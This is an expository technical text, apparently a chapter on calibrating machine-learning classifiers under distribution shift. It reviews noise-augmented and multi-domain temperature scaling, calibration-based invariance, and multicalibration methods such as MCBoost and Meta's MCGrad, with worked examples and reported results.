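One possible remedy is to use a second model that may not make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on broad data, to help estimate how well another network performs. The foundation model's probabilities are nearly uniform, so the method rescales them on the unlabeled target data to match the network's. This makes the network's confidence the reference, although the paper notes that this confidence tends to be too high after a shift.

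A modest number of labeled target images is also enough to estimate the model's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 70%, measuring it on 100 randomly chosen target images gives an average error of about 3.7 percentage points, even if the model is confident in its wrong predictions. In Penso and Goldberger's experiments, the estimators that used unlabeled images were about as accurate.

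## Fitting the correction on several domains

A deployer with no data from the target, labeled or unlabeled, cannot estimate how far accuracy has fallen. The remaining option is to fit the correction on data more varied than the source and hope that this data covers the target. It can be altered copies of the source images, like the pixelated ones in the previous section, or labeled data from several earlier settings, such as different hospitals. Papers on this topic call each setting a domain.

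### Adding noise to the validation images

Altered copies are the cheaper choice, because they need no new labels. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random noise to the validation images and then fit an ordinary correction. They use the model's accuracy to decide how much noise to add:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the clean validation images, and work out the accuracy of random guessing.
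2. Choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels from one to the other.
3. For each level, search for the variance of Gaussian pixel noise that brings the model's accuracy to that level.
4. Pool the ten copies and fit temperature scaling, isotonic regression or another method on them.

If a ten-class model is right on 91% of clean images, the levels are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%.

They tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images that they had rotated, sheared, shifted or zoomed, and seven networks on ImageNet images with blur, snow, noise and other corruptions. The table gives the average ECE on these altered images.

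| Data | Raw | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4 networks) | 0.223 | 0.159 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.077 |
| ImageNet (7 networks) | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.139 | 0.049 |

Noise improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks and temperature scaling on average. But for VGG19, an ImageNet network, it raised the ECE of temperature scaling from 0.045 to 0.093, which is worse than the 0.057 of the network without recalibration. Tomani and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that their approach beat the standard methods for every network.

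On clean, unshifted images, a temperature fitted on the noisy copies left the networks about as badly calibrated as no correction, because a single temperature has to suit both clean images and badly degraded ones. Isotonic regression mostly avoided this problem because its curve can lower the confidence of doubtful predictions and leave confident ones alone. But it can also change the predicted class when there are more than two classes, and with small validation sets it reduced accuracy substantially.

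Isotonic regression fitted with noise also had a higher log loss under shift than the raw network for 10 of the 11 networks. On ImageNet with a 50-layer network, log loss was 2.81 for the raw network, 2.93 for isotonic regression with noise, and 2.65 for temperature scaling with or without noise. Isotonic regression probably has a higher log loss because its step function gives some true classes a probability close to zero. The Brier score penalizes such mistakes less, and isotonic regression with noise had a better Brier score than the raw network in all 11 cases.

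The CIFAR-10 test may overstate how well the method works. The rotations and other changes to the test images grew until accuracy was close to chance or the changes could not be made any stronger. The noisy copies used to fit the correction covered the same range of accuracy, so they were about as hard as the test images. If a deployer's target is only slightly harder than the source, the same procedure would fit the correction on images that are much too hard.

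ObjectNet is a more convincing test because its photographs show familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, which has little to do with pixel noise. For a 50-layer network tested on ObjectNet, Tomani and colleagues found that adding noise to the images used for fitting lowered the ECE of every correction method they tried.

### Labels from other domains

Gong, Lin and colleagues instead use real domains in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021). They train the network on source data and fit the correction on labeled data from other domains, none of which is the target.

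Their argument uses the density ratio from the section on importance weighting. Let w be the ratio between the target and the data used for calibration. If the shift is covariate and the calibration data cover every input that occurs in the target, then for any temperature

|average loss on target − average loss on calibration data| ≤ √(Var(w) × average squared loss on calibration data).

The deployer cannot calculate w without target data, but can try to reduce its variance by adding domains. In the earlier example, 90% of source inputs were easy, compared with 50% in the target, and the variance of w was 1.78. If the deployer adds an equal number of labels from a domain where 30% of inputs are easy, 60% of the pooled inputs are easy and the variance falls to 0.04. The fitted temperature rises from 1.68 to 2.76, much closer to the correct 3.23. Adding a domain with almost only easy inputs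 would not have helped.

Gong and colleagues compared several ways of using the extra domains:

- Fit one temperature on all the calibration domains together.
- Sort the calibration images into eight or nine clusters with similar features, fit a temperature for each cluster, and give each new image the temperature of the nearest cluster.
- Fit a linear regression that predicts a cluster's temperature from its average features, and apply it to each new image.
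- Average the logits that these three methods produce.

For Office-Home, they trained on one style, calibrated on two and tested on the fourth. For DomainNet, they trained on two styles, calibrated on three and tested on the sixth. The table shows average ECE, with the share recovered in parentheses.

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| Source temperature | 0.105 | 0.169 |
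| One pooled temperature | 0.068 (56%) | 0.078 (61%) |
| Nearest cluster | 0.070 (53%) | 0.064 (70%) |
| Regression on clusters | 0.069 (54%) | 0.093 (51%) |
| Average of the three | 0.065 (60%) | 0.067 (69%) |
| Oracle | 0.039 | 0.020 |

Most of the benefit came from pooling the domains. The regression was the least reliable method on DomainNet, probably because it had only nine clusters to learn from and had to relate hundreds of features to temperature.

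For comparison, Gong and colleagues report a share of 25% for TransCal and −3% for weighted temperature scaling on Office-Home. They took these figures from the original papers, which used different networks, so the comparison is loose. The methods also need different data, with importance weighting requiring unlabeled images from the target and pooling requiring labeled images from two additional domains.

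Pooling worsened calibration when the target was easier than the calibration domains. On three of the twelve Office-Home combinations, all four methods calibrated worse than the source temperature and the raw network. The targets were ordinary photographs or product pictures. The networks were right about 60% of the time on these targets, compared with 46% on artwork and 38% on clip art. For a network trained on product pictures and tested on photographs, a temperature fitted on artwork and clip art gave an ECE of 0.108, compared with 0.072 for the source temperature and 0.046 for the raw network. The pooled temperature was probably too high, which would make the network underconfident on the photographs.

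### Predicting a temperature for each input

A single temperature fitted to pooled data from several domains can be wrong in every domain even when it is right on average. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) show this in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, using ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted ImageNet photographs. They treat each kind of corruption at each intensity as a domain. For one network, the pooled temperature gave an ECE of 0.009 on all the calibration domains together, but the ECE averaged 0.070 when measured on each domain separately.

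Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, instead predicts the temperature from the input:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature T_k on the labeled data from each domain k.
2. Compute the network's features φ(x) for every example in these data, and pair them with the temperature of the example's domain.
3. Fit a linear regression by choosing the weights θ that minimize Σ (θ · φ(x) − T_k)² over all examples.
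4. Give a new input the temperature T(x) = θ · φ(x), and divide its logits by T(x).

The user does not have to know which domain a new input comes from. Two inputs with the same logits can get different confidences if their features differ, which is impossible with a single temperature.

Take a two-class model that gives every prediction a margin of 4 and has one feature that measures blur. In the first domain, blur is 0 and accuracy is 90%, so the temperature is 1.82. In the second, blur is 1 and accuracy is 70%, so it is 4.72. The regression line is

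T = 1.82 + 2.90 × blur.

Suppose a new domain has a blur of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.85. The line gives T = 2.55 and a confidence of 0.83, which is 0.02 too low. A pooled temperature would match the average accuracy of the two training domains and give a confidence of 0.80, which is 0.05 too low.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on domains they had not used for calibration. On ImageNet-C, they calibrated on clean images and the mildest and most severe corruptions, then tested on the three severity levels in between. The other datasets are RxRx1, microscope images of cells from different experiments, and GLDv2, photographs of landmarks held by different clients. The table gives the average ECE within each new domain.

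| Data | Raw | Pooled temperature | Multi-domain temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (4 networks) | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| RxRx1 (3 networks) | 0.238 | 0.129 | 0.052 |
| GLDv2 (3 networks) | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.093 |

The method had the lowest average error for all ten combinations of network and dataset. It beat the pooled temperature on more than half of the domains in each dataset and was slightly worse on the rest. The largest gains came on domains where the pooled temperature had an ECE above 0.08. More flexible regressions did not do much better than the linear one.

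The experiments had no target-label oracle, so we can't calculate the share recovered. The gain on the cell images is large, especially given that only four experiments were available for calibration. The gain on the landmarks is small. For a 50-layer network, average confidence on a new client's photographs still differed from accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the pooled temperature. The features may contain little information about why the network does better on one client's photographs than on another's.

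### Targets outside the range

A correction that works on every calibration domain also works on any mixture of them. If 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right in each of three hospitals, then 80% are right in any combination of their patients. Calibration on the pooled data doesn't guarantee this, as in the example of photographs and cartoons in the first section.

For targets that are not mixtures, Yu and colleagues adapt a general upper bound on error. Apart from sampling error, it has three parts:

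- the correction's average error on the calibration domains;
- half the distance between the target's inputs and those of a mixture of the calibration domains;
- the error of the best single correction for both the mixture and the target.

Under conditional shift, the last part of the bound can be large even if the inputs match perfectly. It also depends on target labels, so the deployer cannot calculate the bound in advance.

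In the blur example, suppose a target has a blur of 2 and accuracy has fallen to 50%. The line gives a temperature of 7.62 and a confidence of 0.63, which is 0.13 too high but much better than the 0.80 from the pooled temperature. For an unusually sharp image with a blur of −0.7, the line gives a temperature of −0.21, which is unusable because it reverses the order of the classes. If the target is a set of sharp drawings that the model classifies correctly half the time, the blur feature stays at 0, so its confidence stays at 0.90.

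Yu and colleagues tested extrapolation by calibrating on the four milder intensities of corruption and testing on the most severe.

| Network | Raw | Pooled temperature | Multi-domain temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.115 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 0.091 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| ViT-Base | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.062 |

Multi-domain scaling beat the pooled temperature on all four networks, but the errors were higher than for the intermediate intensities. EfficientNet-b1 would have done better with no correction. Yu and colleagues suggest that its training on altered images made it better than ordinary networks at handling severe corruption.

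Gong and colleagues found the same pattern. When they ordered the styles from least to most realistic, calibration error was lowest for targets near the middle, such as artwork in Office-Home and sketches in DomainNet, and higher at both ends. The worst results came from extrapolating with their cluster regression. For a network trained on infographics and paintings, a regression fitted on quick drawings, sketches and clip art raised the ECE on photographs from 0.073 with the source temperature to 0.241. The nearest-cluster method, which can only reuse temperatures it has already fitted, had an ECE of 0.092.

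### Calibration and spurious features

Corrections applied after training don't change the network's features. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that calibration on every training domain at once also gives information about which features a model uses.

Suppose a model gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. The features behind that 0.9 evidently relate to illness differently in each hospital. They may include a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label changes between domains, such as technicians' marks on X-rays. If the model is calibrated in both hospitals, a score corresponds to the same rate of illness in each, so knowing the hospital adds nothing to the prediction. Wald and colleagues call such a model invariant. They also prove that,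 conversely, if each score corresponds to the same rate of illness in every training domain, one recalibration curve can calibrate the model on all of them.

Even so, a model can be calibrated on two domains and still depend on a spurious feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often. A stable feature has mean y and variance 1, and a technician's mark has mean μy and variance v. The model adds the two into a score s. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of y = +1 are

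2s × (1 + μ) / (1 + v).

In hospital A, μ = 1 and v = 1, so the log-odds are 2s. In hospital B, μ = 2 and v = 2, so the log-odds are also 2s. A model that outputs σ(2s) is perfectly calibrated in both, although it relies on the mark. In hospital C, μ = −1 and v = 1, so the log-odds are zero for every s, and the model is right half the time regardless of its confidence.

If hospital C had been in the training set, no model of this form that used the mark could have been calibrated on all three. Wald and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. They assume that the features are Gaussian within each class, that class frequencies are the same in every domain, and that only the spurious features change between domains. With d spurious features and more than 2d training domains, a classifier calibrated on all the training domains must, except in rare coincidences,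 give every spurious feature a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated on any new domain of the same kind.

They prove a similar result for linear regression when some features cause the outcome and their distribution may also change. The result requires more domains than there are spurious features, and also more than the number of causal features plus two.

Neural networks can have hundreds of features, so few deployers will have enough domains to meet these conditions. The theorems also assume perfect calibration and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe them as motivation for their methods more than a full justification. The assumption about class frequencies also matters, because if illness is simply more common in one hospital, a model that uses only stable features will be miscalibrated there, and its calibration error will falsely look like evidence that it relies on a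 spurious feature.

### A calibration penalty on real shifts

Wald and colleagues turned the idea into three practical methods. The simplest is to choose, from the models that are accurate enough on the training domains, the one with the lowest average ECE there. Another is a version of isotonic regression that minimizes the squared error on whichever training domain has the largest error, instead of the average over the pooled data. The third, CLOvE, adds a penalty to the training loss. For each domain with m examples, the penalty is

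(1/m²) Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) k(pᵢ, pⱼ),

summed over all pairs of examples i and j. Here p is the confidence, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is close to 1 when two confidences are similar and smaller when they differ. If answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time, the differences c − p cancel out. If they are right only 60% of the time, the differences average −0.3 and the penalty is positive. Training still needs the ordinary loss as well, because a model that always predicts the base rate has no penalty when the base rate is the same in every domain.

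The experiments used datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for networks with ordinary training. The land-use figure is accuracy on the worst unseen region, and the toxic-comment figure is the average over demographic groups.

| Task | Original | Pooled isotonic | Worst-domain isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
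| Tumors in scans from a new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

The main comparison does not report calibration error on the unseen domains, so these gains in accuracy are not direct evidence of better calibration. Not all of them support the theory about spurious features, either. With two classes, isotonic regression leaves the underlying features unchanged and can change accuracy only by moving the score at which the prediction flips. On toxic comments, ordinary pooled isotonic regression accounts for 13 of the 17 points that CLOvE gained. On the tumor scans, the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over four training runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

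The satellite images are better evidence for the penalty, because CLOvE gained 11.5 points there and pooled isotonic regression gained less than one. CLOvE does not apply to the regression task of estimating wealth from satellite images. On that task, worst-domain isotonic regression raised the ordinarily trained network's correlation only from 0.832 to 0.834.

To test whether ECE can help choose between models, Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on handwritten digits whose color predicts the label during training but is misleading at test time. The average ECE on the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on the test domain. This is a favorable case, because the researchers built the data around a single spurious feature and the training domains differ in how well it predicts the label.

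### Similar and dissimilar domains

Extra domains help most when the new domain differs from them in the same ways that they differ from each other. Gong and colleagues collected images of unit formations from ten maps in the computer game StarCraft II, using four maps for training, four for calibration and two for testing. Their method lowered ECE on the test maps from the raw network's 0.234 to 0.063, compared with 0.052 for an oracle. It closed 94% of the gap, a much larger share than it closed across artistic styles.

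A change of style remains difficult to correct for, as in the 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues on an unseen style of picture. For language models, a change of task may be a larger shift than a change of style. A later section covers Afrin and Shihab's test of multi-domain temperature scaling on judges applied to a new task. Domains can also overlap, as when patients are grouped by both hospital and age, and the next section covers these cases.

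A deployer with several labeled domains can also train the network on them instead of reserving them for calibration. When Gong and colleagues trained and calibrated on three Office-Home styles together, average accuracy on the fourth rose from 51.6% to 63.4%. Average ECE was 0.070, about the same as when they trained on one style and calibrated on the other two. Compared with the pooled temperature in that one-style setup, ECE fell from 0.075 to 0.034 on photographs but rose from 0.100 to 0.160 on clip art.

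## Multicalibration and estimates for populations not yet seen

Fitting a separate correction for each domain works only if every example belongs to exactly one domain, but people usually belong to several groups at once. A 70-year-old smoker belongs to her age group, her hospital's patients and her country's smokers, so separate corrections would give her three different probabilities. Multicalibration requires a single set of probabilities that is calibrated within each of these groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a fairness condition, to stop models from being systematically wrong about minorities. It also helps under distribution shift, because a new population is often a new mix of familiar groups.

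### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let p(x) be the predicted probability for input x, and let y be the outcome, either 1 or 0. To recalibrate a classifier's confidence, let y be 1 when its answer is correct. The user chooses a collection of weightings, which are functions c(x) that give each input a weight. A weighting can represent a group, with weight 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, or it can be a density ratio.

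Multiaccuracy requires the weighted average error to be close to zero for every weighting in the collection:

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. For groups, this means that the average prediction in each group is close to the group's true rate.

Multicalibration requires the same at every level of prediction v:

E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x) = v] = 0, up to a tolerance.

Under multicalibration, 30% of older patients with a prediction of 0.3 must turn out to be ill, and the same must hold for every other prediction level and group. Multiaccuracy is weaker because errors at different levels can cancel in a group's average, as they did in the ten predictions in the first section.

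Researchers do not always use the names consistently. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) define "multicalibration" by the weaker condition, though they note that others call that condition multiaccuracy.

The tolerance α applies to an average over the whole source, so it protects small groups less. With α = 0.01, the average error is at most 0.02 in a group that makes up half of the source, but it can reach 0.5 in a group that makes up 2%.

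### The MCBoost algorithm

MCBoost corrects a trained model until it meets the condition:

1. Take the model's predictions on labeled source data held out from training.
2. Audit them by fitting a simple model, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, to the residuals y − p(x). The fitted function c(x) shows where the predictions are too low or too high.
3. Compute the average of c(x)(y − p(x)), preferably on separate data. If it is α or less, stop.
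4. Otherwise, add a small multiple of c(x) to the predictions and go back to step 2.

The model used in step 2 determines the collection. A linear regression searches over linear weightings, and a decision tree searches over groups defined by a few yes-or-no questions.

Suppose a survey has equal numbers of young non-smokers, young smokers, older non-smokers and older smokers, and the model predicts a 0.30 chance of death within 15 years for everyone. The collection contains four overlapping groups: the young, the old, smokers and non-smokers. The true rate among older people is 0.45, so their average residual is 0.15. They make up half of the data, so their violation is 0.075. Smokers have a true rate of 0.40, so their violation is 0.05. The violation for the young is -0.075, equal in size to that for the old, so the algorithm can start with either group. Here it starts by adding 0.15 to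 every older person's prediction. The table shows this round and the next three, using full steps for simplicity.

| | True rate | Start | Old +0.15 | Young −0.15 | Smokers +0.10 | Non-smokers −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young non-smokers | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Young smokers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Older non-smokers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
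| Older smokers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The average is now right in all four groups, so the algorithm stops. But every prediction is still off by 0.05, because no group in the collection separates, for example, older smokers from other smokers. The predictions are multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. To get multicalibration, one can audit people with similar predictions separately within each group. Among older people with a prediction of 0.55, the true rate is 0.60, so the audit would find the remaining error.

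If the average residuals are exact, the algorithm stops after fewer than 1/α² rounds. When a group has a share s of the data and an average residual r, adding r to its predictions lowers the expected Brier score by s × r². The algorithm makes this change only when s × |r| is above α, so each round lowers the score by more than α². The score starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, which limits the number of rounds. With limited data, later rounds may fit noise.

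### From the source to a new population

Suppose the shift is covariate, every target input also occurs in the source, and the density ratio w(x) is one of the weightings in the collection. Then the average error on the target is

E_target[y − p(x)] = E_source[w(x)(y − p(x))], by the identity behind importance weighting,

= E_source[c(x)(y − p(x))] for some c in the collection, because w is in it,

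which is between −α and α, by multiaccuracy on the source.

MCBoost never uses target data, so the same predictions work for every target whose density ratio is in the collection. Importance weighting needs a new density ratio and a new fit for each target.

In the example, suppose 80% of the target is old and half of each age group still smokes. The density ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the old and 0.4 for the young. This is 1.6 times one weighting in the collection plus 0.4 times another, so the average error is at most 1.6α + 0.4α = 2α. Here α is zero, and the average prediction and the true rate are both 0.39. The original model would still have predicted 0.30.

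This keeps only the average accurate. Each prediction is still off by 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05 on this target and on any other mix of the four kinds of people. That error is acceptable for estimating how many people in a region will die, but not for deciding whom to treat.

To protect calibration at each confidence level, the collection must also contain the density ratio multiplied by an indicator for each bin of predictions. For a bin B, the same derivation gives

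|E_target[1{p(x) in B}(y − p(x))]| ≤ α.

The ECE is the sum of these terms over the bins, so with ten bins it is at most 10α. Ye and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Multicalibration Boosting*. If the collection contains every product of a possible density ratio and a weighting that matters on the target, multicalibration carries over to the target for all of those weightings.

If the density ratio is not in the collection, take the closest weighting c that is. The error on the target then has an extra term, E_source[(w(x) − c(x))(y − p(x))]. Since y − p(x) is between −1 and 1,

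|average error on target| ≤ α + E_source|w(x) − c(x)|.

Suppose 40% of the target population are older smokers, 40% are young non-smokers, and older non-smokers and young smokers make up 10% each. Half of the people are still old and half still smoke, so the shares of all four groups are unchanged. But the true rate is now 0.33 and the average prediction is 0.30, an error of 0.03. The bound allows an error of up to 0.60, because the closest weighting gives everyone a weight of 1 while the true ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. The bound can be far larger than the actual error, and a deployer without target data cannot compute it.

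### Mortality and voting rates

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys linked to death records, with NHANES (20,050 adults) as the source and NHIS (19,738 adults) as the target. They used covariates such as age, sex, ethnicity, income, smoking and health to estimate the share of people who died within 15 years. This share was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target, largely because the source had twice the proportion of people aged 75 or over and a much smaller proportion of White people.

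They compared MCBoost with propensity-score weighting, which is what statisticians call importance weighting when a classifier estimates the ratio. They also tested a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the source with or without these weights. MCBoost started from the unweighted forest and audited it with a linear regression. The table gives absolute errors in percentage points for the whole target and for 12 overlapping groups by sex, age and ethnicity.

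| Method | Fitted for this target? | Whole target | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source average | No | 10.10 | 6.50 | 18.55 |
| Weighting | Yes | 2.37 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| Weighting, separately per group | Yes | – | 1.66 | 5.23 |
| Forest trained with weights | Yes | 0.35 | 2.10 | 5.40 |
| Forest | No | 1.11 | 2.14 | 6.03 |
| Forest with MCBoost | No | 0.52 | 1.11 | 2.19 |

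MCBoost had the lowest average error across the groups and the lowest worst-group error, without using the target for fitting. Only the forest trained with weights had a lower error on the target as a whole.

Most of the improvement over the source average came from the forest, though, because its predictions already depend on age and health. MCBoost removed about half of the remaining error, both overall and on average over the groups. It improved on the forest in 11 of the 12 groups, but for people aged 75 or over the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

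Small errors in percentage points can still be large relative to the rate. MCBoost estimated that 4.0% of people aged 18 to 24 would die within 15 years, when the true figure was 2.2%. Some of the errors may also be due to chance. The source has only about 310 people in the "other" ethnic category, and the mortality rate in a sample of that size has a standard error of about two points, roughly MCBoost's error for that group.

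This was a fairly favorable test for covariate shift, because both surveys covered the same country at about the same time. Kim and colleagues measured only averages, so the results do not show whether individual probabilities were calibrated on the target.

Their other experiment used 31,319 interviews from online opt-in panels to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 midterm election. To make the shift more extreme, they estimated the density ratio between these interviews and a set of higher-quality surveys, then raised it to increasing powers. With a power of 3, a group that was twice as common in the target as in the opt-in interviews becomes eight times as common, before rescaling. Kim and Kern (2022) explain in *Universal Adaptability*, their slides on the same work, that the synthetic targets were weighted samples from the opt-in interviews. The relation between covariates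 and voting therefore stayed the same by construction.

MCBoost's results depended on the auditor. With a linear regression as auditor, its error was low and close to that of propensity weighting, and its estimates varied less than those from unclipped weighting. With a decision tree, it did well when a tree had also generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a logistic regression had generated it. The theory predicts such errors when the density ratio lies outside the collection.

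*Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (Ye and Li, 2024) extends the method to studies in which some people drop out before researchers learn when they die or fall ill. Ye and Li replace each person's outcome with a number based on how much the estimated survival curve changes when that person is left out, then run the audit on these numbers. They report that their method matched or beat propensity weighting, including in a test on two large heart disease studies.

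### Weightings that depend on the label

All of this assumes covariate shift. If older smokers in the target die more often than those in the source, no weighting c(x) can represent the change, because both populations may have the same distribution of inputs.

In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) allow weightings h(x, y) that depend on the label as well as the input. For example, a weighting can give more weight to older smokers who died than to those who survived. The density ratio between any target and the source is such a weighting, provided every combination of input and label in the target also occurs in the source. If a model is multicalibrated for a collection of weightings that includes this ratio, it is calibrated on the target even under conditional shift.

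When the weightings are the density ratios between each training domain and the pooled data, the condition is the same as calibration in every training domain, so Wald and colleagues' result on invariance is a special case. Wu and colleagues extend that result to approximate calibration and to sets of possible targets that nobody has sampled as separate domains.

But a richer collection can be impossible to satisfy if its weightings depend on the label. When all weightings depend only on x, a model that predicts the true probability for every input satisfies them all. Suppose instead that the collection includes h(x, y) = y, which keeps only the people who died. A model is calibrated on them only if it gives each of them a probability of 1. To be calibrated on the source as well, it would have to predict every death and every survival with certainty.

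The two-world example from the first section shows the same problem. If one weighting turns the source into world A and another turns it into world B, a multicalibrated model would have to give the same input a probability of both 1/4 and 3/4. So the proof still applies when weightings depend on the label. The user still has to decide which changes in the relation between input and label are possible, and the model can only use features that are reliable under all of them. Wu and colleagues prove that guarding against more such changes leaves the model with fewer useful features.

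Their algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel, repeats three steps:

1. Sort the training examples into levels by the model's current prediction.
2. At each level, fit a linear regression that predicts the label from the weightings h(x, y).
3. Retrain the model to predict the regression's output from x alone.

If the training data come from labeled domains, the weightings are the outputs of a classifier that predicts an example's domain from x and y. If they come from a single source, the weighting is the squared error of a previously trained model, on the assumption that this model tends to make large errors on rare subgroups.

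Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three regression tasks: predicting income for people in new occupations, wealth in new countries from satellite images, and a ship's power use in new weather. The table gives results with all settings chosen on training data. For wealth, the measure is the lower of the correlations between predicted and true values in urban and rural areas.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best rival | MC-PseudoLabel | Trained on target labels | Gap closed |
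|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (error) | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.428 | 0.332 | 38% |
| Wealth (correlation) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9% |
| Ship power (error) | 1.92 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.18 | 42% |

Only the income result is clearly better than the best rival's. For wealth and ship power, the differences are much smaller than the reported uncertainties of 0.07 and 0.20.

The percentages are not comparable with the shares recovered in earlier sections, because the oracle here is a whole model trained on the target, not just a recalibrated one. The experiments measure accuracy, not calibration. The wealth results are correlations, which stay the same if every prediction is doubled, so they don't show whether the predictions are on the right scale. Wu and colleagues leave classification to future work.

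### The choice of collection

One objection is that the collection must anticipate the shift, so the deployer still needs to know a good deal about the target. More generally, *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) describes covariate shift as "hopeless" if the density ratio is unknown and can take any form, and states that no guarantee can be expected without further assumptions.

Ye and Li (2026) weaken the objection somewhat by proving that MCBoost protects all sums of the weightings the auditor searches, as well as the weightings themselves. This adds little in the smoking example, because sums of the four groups cover any density ratio that is a function of age plus a function of smoking, but not one that depends on the combination. But sums of small decision trees can approximate a very wide range of functions. A deployer therefore does not have to list the likely targets,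 only to choose an auditor whose sums can approximate their density ratios.

The guarantee also depends on the auditor finding large errors when they exist. Ye and Li assume that the auditor always finds a weighting whose violation, adjusted for the size of the weights, is at least κ times the largest possible. When the algorithm stops, no weighting with a root mean square of 1 has a violation above 2α/κ. If the auditor is poor at finding errors, κ is small and the guarantee is weak, even though the algorithm has stopped normally.

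Their simulations show the same dependence. The simulated data had five continuous features and two binary ones representing sex and ethnicity. When neither the model nor the auditor had access to the binary features, no auditor did much to correct errors in the groups those features defined. When the targets were curved regions of the feature space, corrections with decision trees helped much more than constant or linear ones. Ye and Li recommend trees as the safer choice when little is known about the shift. But in the voting experiment, the tree auditor did worse than the linear one on two of the three kinds of shift.

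### The price of a rich collection

A richer collection also needs more source labels, because the algorithm must distinguish real violations from noise in many more places. In Ye and Li's analysis, the number of labels must grow in proportion to V / α², apart from logarithmic terms. V is the VC dimension, which measures how many patterns the auditor can fit and is about the number of coefficients for a linear auditor. Halving α or quadrupling the number of coefficients therefore takes four times as many labels.

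How much this matters depends on the target. For a density ratio w, the bound on the average error is 2α/κ multiplied by the root mean square of w. With n source labels, α is about √(V/n), and n divided by the mean square of w is the effective sample size from the section on importance weighting. The bound is therefore proportional to

√(V / effective sample size).

So multicalibration does not avoid the loss of effective sample size that comes with weighting. In the earlier example, where 1% of source inputs and half of target inputs were hard, 100 labels still have an effective sample size of about four. The factor V reflects the added difficulty of covering every target in the collection at once.

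Stronger guarantees can require far more labels. Wu and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, calibration across a rich enough collection of weightings makes a model's squared error on every target nearly as low as possible. But for a model with ten prediction levels, guaranteeing a squared error within 0.3 of the best requires a squared calibration error below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for every weighting. No realistic dataset could confirm an error that small, and always predicting 0.5 already guarantees a squared error within 0.25 of the best. The theorem shows that calibration and low squared error are compatible, but it gives no useful guarantee for a real model.

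More auditing can also make predictions worse. In Ye and Li's simulations, squared error rose again when the algorithm ran for too long, and it was slightly higher when the data were divided into more groups and levels. Stopping at the round with the lowest error in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, worked well. This limits overfitting to the source but does not test how accurate the predictions are on the target.

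A deployer can catch some problems before anyone relies on the predictions by checking unlabeled target data for kinds of people who are common there but rare or absent in the source. As Kim and Kern point out, multicalibration cannot create information about people the source does not contain.

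## Multicalibration in production at Meta and on language models

The mortality and voting experiments tested multicalibration on known source and target populations. Meta has since used it on a far larger scale, and researchers have applied it to language models. Both mainly aimed to calibrate probabilities for every kind of user or question a system already handles, so their results are only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

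### Correcting scores with boosted trees

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Meta uses to correct models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The method fits gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees whose outputs are summed, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees take the input's features and the base model's score.

Suppose a model predicts whether a post breaks a website's rules. Among the posts it scores 0.30, 45% of those from new accounts break the rules, compared with 20% of those from old accounts. Platt scaling has to give all these posts the same corrected score. A tree can split on account age and then on the score, so it can add 0.65 to the logit for these posts when they come from new accounts and subtract 0.54 when they come from old ones.

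The user chooses the features, and the trees search for combinations of features and scores where predictions and outcomes disagree, so nobody has to list "new accounts" as a group. According to Tax and colleagues, many engineers at Meta had not used earlier methods because they struggled to say which groups mattered.

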